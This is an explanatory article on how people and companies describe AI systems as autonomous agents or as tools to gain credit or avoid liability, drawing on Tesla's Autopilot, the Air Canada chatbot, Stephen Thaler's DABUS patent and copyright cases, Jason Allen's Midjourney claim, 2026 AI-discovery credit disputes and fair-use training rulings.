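# Describing AI as an Autonomous Agent or as a Mere Tool, and Who Gains from Switching

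## What it means to call an AI system an agent or a tool

People who build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI) describe it either as an agent that drives, decides, invents or talks to customers, or as a tool that people use to do these things. The same company may use both descriptions. Tesla sells a driving feature called Autopilot, a name that suggests the car drives itself, but after accidents the company has said that drivers misused the feature. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss et al., 2022) cites this as a case of scapegoating the user.

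An agent description presents an AI system as acting, deciding or creating by itself. A tool description presents the system as an instrument whose results belong to the people who make or use it. Switching means using the agent description in one setting and the tool description in another, depending on which benefits the speaker. The speaker may be a developer (the organisation that builds or trains the system), a deployer (the organisation that uses it with its own customers, staff or data), or an individual user or litigant. A speaker can switch without saying anything false, because both descriptions are often true.

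One common tactic, the autonomous-AI defence, is to argue that a defendant is not liable because the AI caused the harm by itself. Another, AI washing, is to overstate what an AI system does, or how much it does without people, to win customers or investors.

Scholars also argue for one description or the other on its merits. Calo (2017), in *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, discusses the work of Neil Richards and William Smart, who want courts to treat robots as tools and use the term "Android Fallacy" for treating a machine differently because it resembles a person. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, holds that the newest systems are "not mere tools, but actors", because they carry out long tasks with little human involvement. Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, rejects the choice and places AI systems on a continuum between tools and people. The disagreement is partly about machines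 and partly about the word "agent".

### Autonomy, agency and personhood

Engineers who call a system an agent are usually referring to its technical autonomy, or how far it chooses its own steps without a person directing each one. In this sense, an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems, such as by sending email, running code or buying things. Kolt explains that developers build agents by taking a language model, a program that generates text, and adding planning (splitting a large task into smaller ones), memory (searchable outside storage) and access to other software. An agent asked to arrange a holiday would compare destinations, draft an itinerary and book the flights.

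*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats technical autonomy as continuous and multidimensional, depending on how far a system directs itself, how far it can manage without help, and where people deploy it. For example, an agent that may search the web freely but needs approval for every payment is more autonomous in searching than in paying.

In law, an agent is a person or company authorised to act for another, the principal, who is bound by those acts and may be liable for them. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American common law, both must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. According to a comment in the Restatement, computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and cannot be principals or agents.

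Kolt reports this as the apparent consensus but notes that the comment applies only "at present" and cites a single article. Some scholars would apply agency law more readily as a system's autonomy grows. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, objects that agency law would then be least helpful in the cases where people most need it. A principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so a company whose software acted far outside its intended role might escape liability by calling it an agent in the legal sense.

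The legal meaning of "agent" can confuse even in a dispute about software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 ruling in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, so the court did not have to decide whether a screening program can be an agent.

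Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties and to be sued in one's own name. Humans and companies have it, but no AI system does. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) records that legislators in Idaho and Utah have declared that AI is not a legal person. It also discusses an objection to granting AI legal personhood from Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who fear "responsibility laundering", in which people avoid blame by shifting it to an artificial person.

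A system can have considerable technical autonomy without being a legal agent or a legal person. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a start-up whose founder uses a team of AI agents instead of hiring staff. One of them searches patent databases for blueprints that might inspire the company's first prototype. It can choose where to search and what to return without the founder directing each search. Under the Restatement, it is still an instrument, not the founder's legal agent. It is not a legal person either, so if the prototype infringes a patent, the patent holder cannot sue the software and must seek a remedy from the company or the founder. Holding the founder vicariously liable (answerable for a wrong that another committed) may also be difficult, even if the software did something that would be a crime or a civil wrong had a human done it.

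### Benefits and burdens

People choose to call an AI system an agent or a tool either to gain something, such as a patent or a sale, or to avoid something, such as paying damages. There are real cases of all four combinations of description and motive.

| | To seek a benefit | To avoid a burden |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent description** | Stephen Thaler named his AI system DABUS as the inventor on patent applications | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements |
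| **Tool description** | Jason Allen claimed copyright in an image that he made with the generator Midjourney | Tesla blamed drivers for misusing Autopilot |

The common summary "autonomous for credit, tool for liability" fits Thaler and Tesla but not Allen or Air Canada. Allen needed the machine to be a tool so that he could be the author, while Air Canada needed its chatbot to be separate from the company to avoid liability.

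Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, predicted the half that the summary misses. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) uses "emergence" for behaviour that arises when a system interacts with its surroundings and that people cannot always foresee. He expected people to "downplay emergence" when a system produces benefits they might capture and to "emphasize emergence" when it causes harm. His prediction fits Allen and Air Canada but not Thaler and Tesla, so it and the summary each cover two of the four cases.

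Which description helps a speaker depends on the rule or market they face. American copyright goes only to human authors, so an applicant has a reason to describe the AI as a tool. Car buyers may pay more for a car that drives itself, so a seller has a reason to describe the car as an agent. When something goes wrong, though, the carmaker can blame the driver by describing the car as a tool the driver was using. An airline whose chatbot misinforms a passenger has no driver to blame, so if it wants to deny that the words were its own, it has to attribute them to the chatbot as an agent.

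Under Tesla's argument, an injured person can still sue the driver, whereas Air Canada's would have left them with only a chatbot, which has no legal personhood and no money.

The table records what each speaker wanted, and not all of them got it. A Canadian tribunal, for example, rejected Air Canada's argument in 2024. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the decision came from a simple consumer dispute and does not bind American courts. But the firm takes the decision, along with work by Singapore's media regulator, as a sign that an AI system's autonomy is unlikely to be a complete defense against liability.

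### When switching is a contradiction

A speaker contradicts themselves when they assert and deny the same fact about the same system. If a company tells its customers that no employee sees the chatbot's answers before they go out, but tells a court that an employee approves every one, at least one of those statements is false. Calling the chatbot "autonomous" to customers and "only software" in court would not be a contradiction, because autonomous software is still software. Identifying a contradiction therefore requires comparing specific factual claims rather than labels. A product name such as Autopilot is barely a factual claim by itself. Whether Tesla contradicted itself depends on what it told buyers about the need to keep watching the road and what it later told courts about the same cars.

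Cooper and colleagues describe a manoeuvre that can meet the test. They imagine a tumour-detection system that is 94 per cent accurate both in trials and in use, and that misses a patient's tumour. The developers can reply that the system performed as expected, since a known share of misses was part of the specification. If nobody accepts that as an excuse for the harm to this patient, the developers can call the miss a "bug", and if that fails too, they can return to the specification. Cooper and colleagues call this a "see-saw". Developers contradict themselves if they say of the same missed tumour both that the system worked to specification and that it did not. A lawyer can argue without contradiction that the miss was within specification and that, *even if it was not*, the hospital should have caught it, because the second argument is conditional.

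Much of what looks like self-contradiction is either one speaker describing different systems or different speakers disagreeing. A carmaker that sells a driver aid and also runs driverless taxis can correctly call the aid a tool and the taxis autonomous. A company can also describe two versions of one product differently if an update changed what the software does. Firms also take opposite sides against each other, but the AI industry has no single position for them to contradict. Similarly, Thaler says that a machine invented something and Allen says that a machine was his instrument, but they are two people talking about two systems.

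The hardest cases to sort are those in which one fact bears on two legal questions. If an airline's chatbot composes a reply that no employee has seen, that fact bears on both who wrote the reply and whose statement it is. No employee wrote it, but it may well be the airline's statement. Kolt's article describes AI agents in both ways without inconsistency, as "actors" in terms of what they can do and as instruments under current agency law. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, combine the two descriptions in the term "agentic tool", which means a system that acts with some operational autonomy while its objectives and limits come from human design and use.

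Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, draws a similar philosophical distinction between mechanistic agency, the ability to take in information and act on it, and volitional agency, which requires making decisions in line with one's own desires. Many AI systems have mechanistic agency. But on Christian List and Philip Pettit's account, which Dai uses, an agent is morally responsible only if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Dai argues that AI systems don't meet this standard, especially the requirement of control. On that view, a developer can consistently say "the system chose this" and "the system is not to blame", but still has to say who is to blame.

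### Earlier accounts of the problem

Researchers were studying this confusion in the 1990s, when the machines were ordinary computers. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates. Of these, 83 per cent attributed decision-making or intentions to computers, but only 21 per cent consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. Although the sample is small and unusual, it suggests that people can see a machine as making a decision and still look for someone else to blame.

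Helen Nissenbaum worried about cases in which people stop looking for the humans responsible for a harm. In 1996 she described four barriers to accountability in a society that runs on computers: so many people work on a program that no one is plainly at fault; programmers treat bugs as a natural hazard; people blame the computer; and firms claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. Blaming the computer is plausible, in her account, because computers have taken over "tasks previously performed by humans in positions of responsibility". Once people have one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part that other people played. Nissenbaum compared the computer to the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the death but has no intentions.

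Nissenbaum's point about ownership comes closer to describing the switch between agent and tool than her point about scapegoats, because it considers benefit and burden together. The 2022 paper she co-wrote with Cooper reverses the scapegoat argument, using Tesla to show that a manufacturer can blame the human user as easily as the machine.

Balkin attributed the instability of these descriptions to a "substitution effect," in which people let a robot or an AI system stand in for a human being, but only in certain ways and for certain purposes. They may treat the same system as an object for other purposes, much as people use margarine in place of butter without believing that it is butter. Some of this substitution is instinctive, as when a soldier mourns a bomb-disposal robot, and some is calculated.

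Balkin thought that people could be held liable even when an algorithm is described as an agent. A court might pretend that the algorithm had a guilty mind in order to hold its owner liable as an accomplice or an employer. A speaker who uses the agent description as an excuse is therefore also assuming that if the machine acted, its owner did not, and a court need not accept that assumption.

Calo searched the summaries at the head of American court decisions for the word "robot", set aside the cases about actual robots, and looked at what judges meant by it. They nearly always meant a person without discretion. In *Frye v. Baskin*, a 1950 Missouri case, a boy named John asked a girl who could not drive to take the wheel of his father's Jeep, and gave her directions. She crashed while following them, and the father sued her. The court upheld the jury's verdict in her favour, reasoning that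 she was "the instrumentality by which John drove the car". The Restatement uses almost the same word for computer programs. Describing a person or program as a tool in this way passes responsibility to whoever was in control.

Lawyers know that such comparisons can settle a case. Calo recalls the US Department of Justice arguing that an email is like a postcard, which anyone along the way can read, rather than a sealed letter, which has stronger constitutional protection. Some courts agreed and gave email less protection. He also warns that judges still picture a robot as a machine that cannot depart from its instructions, while real robots increasingly exercise discretion and behave in ways that are hard to predict. The girl in the Jeep turned when John told her to. A court that reasons from her case to an AI agent will have to find the person who gave the direction, but the agent may have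 been given only a general goal.

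## Who gets credit for inventions and discoveries

Patent law also requires people to look for the human behind a machine's output, but here that human stands to gain. A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly over a new product or process in return for publishing how it works. In nearly every country where the question has come up, the inventor must be human, and anyone else who wants the patent must trace their right to it back to that person. Someone whose AI system did much of the work therefore has a good reason to call it a tool. Stephen Thaler, an AI developer in Missouri, instead told patent offices around the world that his machine was the inventor, and almost all of them turned him down.

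### What an inventor has to do

In the United States, an inventor is an "individual" who invented or discovered what the patent covers. Lawyers call the decisive step conception, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody, whose advice the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a person who only states the result they want, explains a known concept or carries out steps that need ordinary skill has not conceived an invention. An inventor must have conceived the invention in at least one of the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what competitors may not copy.

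British law describes the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. The inventor often doesn't own the patent. If a chemist invents a drug as part of her job, her employer can own the patent, but the employer's right still comes through her as the inventor. Officials rarely check who did what because, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the patent office does not have the resources to investigate every claim. Applicants only have to state whom they believe to be the inventor, and officials accept the statement if it is genuine and plausible.

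### What Thaler said his machine did

Thaler's system is called DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science". In October and November 2018 he filed British and European patent applications for two products, a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal pattern of bulges and dents, and a flashing light for attracting attention in an emergency. He filed American applications in July 2019. Thaler and his collaborators, who include the law professor Ryan Abbott, meant these as test cases to establish that AI systems can invent and that their owners can patent the results. He has brought a similar copyright case.

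On the British forms, Thaler named DABUS as the inventor and later added that the invention was "entirely and solely conceived by DABUS". In an accompanying statement, he accepted that a person can sometimes be the inventor of something a machine produced, for example by writing a program to solve a particular problem, choosing the machine's data with skill, or recognising that one of its outputs was inventive.

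Thaler said none of this had happened. He said he had not built DABUS to solve any particular problem and had trained it only in general knowledge of the field, and that the machine itself had identified the result as new and important. He argued that if a person had received the same training and come up with the container, everyone would call that person the inventor.

Thaler still wanted to own the patents, and he kept changing his explanation of why he should. In the European proceedings, he first claimed the right as DABUS's employer. Nine days later he claimed instead to be its "successor in title", meaning someone to whom an earlier holder has passed a right. In 2021 he made a third claim, that the right was his because he owned and had created DABUS. In the United States, he filed a document assigning himself all of DABUS's rights as an inventor and submitted the inventor's sworn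 statement on the machine's behalf.

Thaler also told the European Patent Office (EPO) that "machines should not own patents", because they have no legal personality and cannot own property. He described DABUS as an agent when saying who had invented the container, and as a tool when saying who should profit from it. These descriptions are compatible, since a machine could in principle devise something and still belong to somebody. His claim to be DABUS's successor is harder to defend. The EPO's president called his statements contradictory, because a machine that has no rights cannot transfer any to him.

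### Why DABUS could not be the inventor

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the American court that hears patent appeals, decided whether an AI can be an inventor by interpreting the Patent Act. It held that "individual" in the Act means a human being. The judges noted that Congress had used the pronouns "himself" and "herself" for inventors but not "itself", and that it required inventors to swear that they believed themselves to be the original inventor. Thaler pointed out that the Act uses the broader word "whoever" for those who infringe patents. The judges replied that companies can also infringe patents without being eligible to be inventors. They dismissed as speculative his argument that patents for AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation. They did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI.

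In *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), the EPO's appeal board agreed with Thaler that the rules on what is patentable arguably cover inventions made by AI. It also accepted that the duty to name an inventor might not apply where no human inventor exists. But under the European Patent Convention, the right to a patent belongs to the inventor or a successor in title, and a machine's owner is neither. On this reading, a machine could produce something patentable that nobody has a right to patent. The board said changing this was up to lawmakers.

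Thaler had also argued that the public had a right to know how an invention came about, and that the rules would force applicants to conceal the real inventor by naming a human. The board found no such right, since human inventors can ask the office not to publish their names. It added that applicants can explain the machine's part in the description of the invention. The board also knew of no case law preventing the owner or user of such a machine from naming himself as the inventor.

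In Britain, Thaler compared himself to a farmer who owns a cow and therefore owns her calf, under the doctrine of accession, which gives the owner of a thing ownership of what it produces. The UK Supreme Court rejected the comparison in December 2023 because accession applies to physical property and Thaler was claiming a right to patent an idea. The judges also held that an inventor under the 1977 Patents Act must be a natural person, so DABUS was not an inventor and Thaler could not claim a right through it.

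Thaler also argued that he had designed DABUS to invent, so its output was to be expected. This is slightly at odds with his insistence that he had not contributed to the container, although he could have built a machine to invent in general without having containers in mind.

One British judge, Lord Justice Birss, was willing to let the applications proceed. Dissenting in the Court of Appeal, he agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor but thought Thaler had met the formal requirements by honestly stating what he believed and explaining the basis of his claim. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported that view before the Supreme Court, without success.

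Officials had accepted Thaler's account of DABUS for the purposes of the case, and no British court investigated whether the machine had really devised the container by itself. The Supreme Court noted that Thaler had never claimed to be an inventor who had used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool", and said the outcome might well have been different if he had.

In July 2021, a single judge of the Federal Court of Australia accepted that an AI system could be an inventor, but a full bench overturned the ruling in April 2022. The High Court of Australia then refused to hear Thaler's appeal. *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023), a post on the legal blog IPwars, contrasts the High Court's approach with the British judges' readiness to take his statements at face value.

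South Africa accepted a patent application that named DABUS as the inventor. The law firm Mishcon de Reya attributes this to the country's basic formal requirements. If that is right, the patent is weak evidence that South African law recognises machine inventors. The Federal Circuit gave the patent no weight because the South African office was not interpreting American law.

### Naming Thaler instead

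In Germany, Thaler offered the courts several alternative versions of his application. All concerned the same container and machine, so they show how much the wording mattered. The Federal Court of Justice ruled on each version in *DABUS* (2024).

| What Thaler proposed | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| DABUS as the inventor, "c/o" Thaler | Refused, because only a natural person can be an inventor |
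| No named inventor | Refused, because the applicant must name one even if AI found the solution |
| Thaler as the inventor, with a statement in the description that DABUS created the invention | Refused, because the statement casts doubt on whether Thaler is the inventor |
| Thaler as the inventor, adding that he prompted DABUS to generate the invention | Accepted, because the addition presents DABUS as a means that he used |

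The German court thought there would always be a human to name as inventor because, according to current science, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. A human contribution that significantly influenced the result is enough, even if it was not itself inventive. The judges did not decide whether building or owning the machine would qualify, or whether the person must do something closer to the invention, such as starting the search or choosing among the results. They also did not find that Thaler was the inventor, which the German office does not check at the application stage.

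Thaler's Swiss application originally named DABUS as the inventor and stated that an AI had generated the invention autonomously. In June 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court held in *B-2532/2024* that Thaler himself was an inventor, because he had influenced DABUS sufficiently by providing data and training and had recognised its product as an invention. Thaler had told the British office that DABUS had no special data and had itself recognised the invention.

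Thaler tried naming himself in Britain too. During the Supreme Court hearing, the patent office's barrister said officials would not have objected to a form naming Thaler as the inventor. On 22 December 2023, two days after losing, Thaler filed such a form for a related application. But he attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria".

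The High Court of Justice's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025) upheld the refusal of that form in September. Thaler said that his belief about the facts had not changed, but that the Supreme Court had changed his understanding of the law. The judge replied that the Supreme Court had only confirmed that machines cannot be inventors, and had not changed what makes a human an inventor. Thaler's own account showed that DABUS, not Thaler, had devised the inventions, so the form was "obviously defective".

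Thaler consistently described the AI as an agent and changed only the name on the form, and the court refused him because the name did not match the description. His lawyers complained that an applicant who had not mentioned the AI would have faced no objection. The judge agreed that this was "no doubt correct" and suggested that lawmakers might consider requiring applicants to identify AI-generated inventions. British officials currently accept a human name on the form whether or not that person made the invention, provided the applicant does not disclose that an AI did.

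In November 2025 the same judge refused permission to appeal, in a second High Court of Justice judgment, *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). Thaler's new lawyers argued that whoever devises a program is also the inventor of what the program devises. They also relied on the rule that "a master is responsible". Courts normally use this rule to make an employer pay for harm done by staff, but the lawyers used it to claim a benefit for the employer. The judge saw no real prospect of success, although Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal directly.

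### Companies that need a human inventor

Most companies, unlike Thaler, have an incentive to name people as inventors. Suppose a drug company announces that its AI "discovered" a new molecule, which may impress investors, and then files a patent application naming three of its chemists. Both claims can be true if the AI suggested thousands of molecules and the chemists chose one and altered it until it worked. But the company contradicts itself if it tells investors that the AI designed the final molecule without human input and tells the patent office that the chemists conceived it. A competitor accused of infringing the patent would then have good reason to quote the announcement in court.

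The United States Patent and Trademark Office has changed its approach to such applications. Its guidance of February 2024 allowed people who had used AI to be named as inventors if they had "significantly contributed" to the claimed invention. The office took this test from the law on joint inventors, which courts developed to decide which members of a human team should be named. In effect, examiners had to ask whether the human had done enough to count as an inventor alongside the machine, although the machine could not be named.

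In November 2025 the office replaced that guidance with a version that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or software. The test for joint inventors now applies only when two or more people worked on the invention. When one person works with an AI system, the office applies the ordinary test of whether that person conceived the invention.

The new wording suits companies, but a person must still have conceived the invention. If nobody at the drug company had a definite idea of the molecule before the software produced it, calling the software laboratory equipment does not make one of the chemists the inventor. The guidance also doesn't bind courts, and as of November 2026 American judges had not ruled on the approach. Nixon Peabody expects defendants in infringement cases to argue more often that the patent has no human inventor.

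If the record shows that an AI conceived the invention, a court may declare the patent invalid. The law firm Nixon Peabody reads *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, an American case about wrongly named inventors, as a warning that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including claims to which people did contribute. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that anyone valuing an AI-assisted invention should treat doubt over who invented it as a separate risk and adjust the price. Like the United States, India and European countries require human inventors, as Singh, Sareen and Joshi note in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*.

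Nixon Peabody advises finding at least one human inventor for every claim and keeping proof of what that person contributed. Specific instructions to the AI can serve as proof. If a researcher gives the system genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and tells it to find genes that meet set conditions, the AI is arguably just carrying out her instructions. But if she only asks it to find possible therapies in all the available cancer data, she will need to show that she did something creative afterwards, such as selecting or testing the results.

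Such records may be accurate, but companies now have a financial reason to describe AI as a tool in them. When no human inventor is apparent, the firm suggests considering whether to keep the technology as a trade secret. That avoids naming an inventor, but the public does not learn how the invention works.

### Scientific discoveries in 2026

No law requires a company to name a human when it announces a scientific discovery. A company that sells AI can therefore credit its system without endangering a patent, and the announcement also advertises the product. Scientists who did related work are the most likely to object.

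In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN (2026) reported an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

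Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company had suggested. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them (The New York Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If that is true, the Copenhagen work is unlikely to have reached the agents or the biologists through Claude's chat records. The answers do not address how much people steered the search. Two groups could also have found the same system independently, with or without AI.

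OpenAI faced a different complaint, about credit for a proof whose correctness is not in dispute. In October 2026 it released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof the following month. But *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports the committee's view that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. A new proof by an AI system can still depend on theorems that people spent years establishing, and leaving those people out makes the system's contribution look larger, even if every statement about the system is true.

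Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argue that human and machine contributions can become too entangled to separate. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI system for a report on climate policy, and the system shifts the focus from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adaptation because of recent research it finds. If the user's next instruction builds on that new focus, it is no longer clear whose idea the result was. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the law may have to treat both kinds of contribution alike, for practical reasons and not because machines deserve credit.

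The German court was more optimistic that human contributions would remain identifiable, but its question was easier because naming an inventor required finding only one person whose contribution had mattered, not measuring that contribution against the machine's. Mestre's objection to Anthropic is about the amount of human guidance. The best evidence of that would be the instructions people gave the 950 agents and any results those people discarded.

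## Copyright claims over what AI makes and what it copies

Copyright protects original expression, such as the words of a novel or the lines of a drawing, but not the underlying ideas. In the United States it belongs at first to the author, who must be human, so people who want copyright in AI-made pictures have a reason to call the system a tool. AI developers are usually defendants in copyright disputes, because their systems can reproduce other people's characters, articles and song lyrics. They tend to compare the system to a person when they explain how it learned, and to a machine under the user's control when they explain what it produced.

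### A picture with no human author

Stephen Thaler, who named DABUS as an inventor on his patent applications, also sought to register the copyright in a picture produced by another of his systems, the Creativity Machine. In May 2019 he applied to the US Copyright Office to register the picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing the machine as the author and himself as the owner. He described the work on the application as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused because no human had made the picture.

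Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider. Both times he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" and argued that requiring it was unconstitutional. He also claimed the copyright under the rule on works made for hire, which treats an employer as the author of what employees create. The Office replied that he had no contract with the machine. When he sued, he added the argument that the picture had a human author because he had "provided instructions and directed his AI".

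In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, did not consider that argument. The trial judge had held that Thaler waived it by not making it to the Office, and that he had himself designed the record to test whether a machine's autonomous work can have copyright. On appeal, Thaler argued again that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. But his opening brief addressed the waiver in only one sentence, which said that the judge had misunderstood the record. The appeals judges thought that was too little, so they never decided whether someone who builds and runs such a system can be the author of its pictures.

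The judges held that only a human can be an author under the Copyright Act. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, passes to a widow, widower or children, and is transferred by signature, none of which makes sense for a machine. The judges did not treat any single provision as decisive, since married women in the nineteenth century were authors even when they could not own copyrights. They also noted that wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as things that people own, repair and use. In 1978, a commission that advised Congress had called the computer "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. The work-for-hire rule did not help Thaler either, because it only transfers rights in something a human has already created.

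The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up human authorship in a later case. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) reports that Thaler told the firm he had neither prompted the system nor edited the picture. It is therefore hard to see what instructions he gave, unless he meant how he had built and trained the machine. If he did not mean that, he contradicted himself about what he did, which matters more than his changing the label from "autonomous" to "directed".

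The D.C. Circuit said that its human authorship requirement would not stop people from protecting works they make with AI, because the author can be the person who "created, operated, or used" the system. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* concludes that the requirement will have little practical effect, since applicants need only put a human name on the form. But the Copyright Office has been much stricter with people who did name themselves.

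### Claimants who called the AI a tool

Kristina Kashtanova wrote a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and made its pictures with Midjourney, which generates images from written descriptions. The US Copyright Office registered the comic in September 2022, then learned from Kashtanova's social media posts how the pictures were made. Kashtanova's lawyer argued that Midjourney was only an assistive tool. In February 2023 the Office replaced the registration with a narrower one. According to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026), it covered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. The Office accepted that a person can create with a tool, but doubted that Kashtanova had controlled Midjourney closely enough to decide what the images looked like.

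The U.S. Copyright Office explained its reasoning at length in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025). In its view, a prompt gives the system an idea of what the user wants to see, and the system supplies the expression. One of its examples is a long prompt for a photograph of a cat in spectacles and a robe, reading a Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The resulting picture had all of these, but the prompt did not specify the cat's breed, its pose or the look on its face, or ask for the human hand that held the newspaper. Revising the prompt and trying again does not strengthen the user's claim, because it only produces more chance results to choose from.

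The Office allowed for copyright when people use AI in other ways. A person who feeds in their own drawing may own whatever parts of it remain visible in the output, and a person who arranges or substantially edits AI images may own the arrangement or the edits. The Office also accepted that future systems might give users more control through prompts.

Jason Allen has tested this reasoning in court. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and he applied to register it under his own name without mentioning AI. The U.S. Copyright Office knew of the picture from the press and asked how he had made it. According to the Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen said he had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. It returned four images each time. He chose one, asked for variations on it and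 picked the version he liked best, then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. He would not show the Office his prompts, but said they covered such things as the scene, tone, colours and composition.

The Office offered to register his retouching if he would disclaim the image underneath. Allen declined because he wanted copyright in the whole picture, and he sued in September 2024. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that he has told the judge that using Midjourney is like using a camera. American courts have recognised copyright in photographs since 1884, when the Supreme Court upheld Napoleon Sarony's rights in a portrait of Oscar Wilde.

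The Office agrees that a person can be the author of a work made with a machine. But Sarony had posed his sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. Allen, it argues, was more like a collector who describes a painting to an artist, rejects several attempts and accepts one. Midjourney built each image from random visual noise and patterns in its training data, and Allen could only accept the result or try again. The Office also counts the number of prompts against him, arguing that someone who controlled the expression would not have needed 624 attempts. It quotes his statement that he had "refined this idea over 600 times" and points out that copyright does not protect ideas.

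The argument from the number of attempts is weaker than the rest. A wildlife photographer may take 600 frames to get one good one, and she is still its author. But she chooses where to stand, how to frame the animal and when to press the shutter, and those choices are visible in the picture. Allen's best answer would be to show which features of his picture follow from particular words in his prompts, but he has withheld the prompts.

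Scholars disagree about how much control such a user has. Mukherjee and Chang put image generators at the tool end of their scale, where users keep almost complete control by rewriting prompts and selecting results. They reason that the system's action is predictable because it always makes an image, even if nobody can predict which one. The Office, however, is concerned with which image the system makes.

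In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court took a view closer to Allen's. Li had used Stable Diffusion, another image generator, to make a picture of a young woman, and Liu had published it with a poem after removing Li's watermark. The court held that Li owned the copyright and awarded him 500 yuan, about 70 dollars. Li had chosen and ordered some 150 prompt terms, many listing what he did not want, and had adjusted the settings after seeing the first results. The judges found that these choices reflected his own aesthetic judgement. They reasoned that people who use such software are still creating with a tool, and that its developers, who had no particular picture in mind, were not the authors.

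Li and Allen worked in much the same way, so the outcomes depend on how much unpredictability the decision-maker will tolerate. The Beijing judges focused on Li's decisions, while the American officials focused on what Allen had not determined. Li also gave the court a full account of his prompts and settings, which made his decisions easier to identify.

A federal court in Colorado had not ruled on Allen's case by June 2026. Even a clear ruling may have little bearing on current image software. The Office notes that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, some of which let users correct an image step by step in plain English. It also says it has registered thousands of works whose makers used AI.

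Law360 reports that in April 2025 Allen hired the lawyer who was representing a computer scientist, evidently Thaler, in the challenge to the human-author rule. The same lawyer has therefore argued for one client that a machine created a picture without a human author, and for another that a different system was merely an artist's tool. If both clients had won, nearly every AI picture would have an owner.

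### Training as learning

To build a model, a developer copies large numbers of books, articles or pictures and uses them to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Authors say the developer should have asked them first. Developers reply that the model learned from the works as a person would. This reply describes the model as an agent in its training, although the company's staff chose and copied the works.

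The comparison between AI training and human reading succeeded in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors whose books Anthropic had used to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, held that the training was fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. He wrote that the models had trained on the books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", and that nobody expects readers to pay again each time they recall a book or draw on it in their own writing. He likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books.

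Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, objected to that last comparison. He thought teaching children to write was nothing like building a product that lets one person produce countless competing works. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. The disagreement matters for fair use because even a machine that learns just as a person does can flood a market in a way that no person could.

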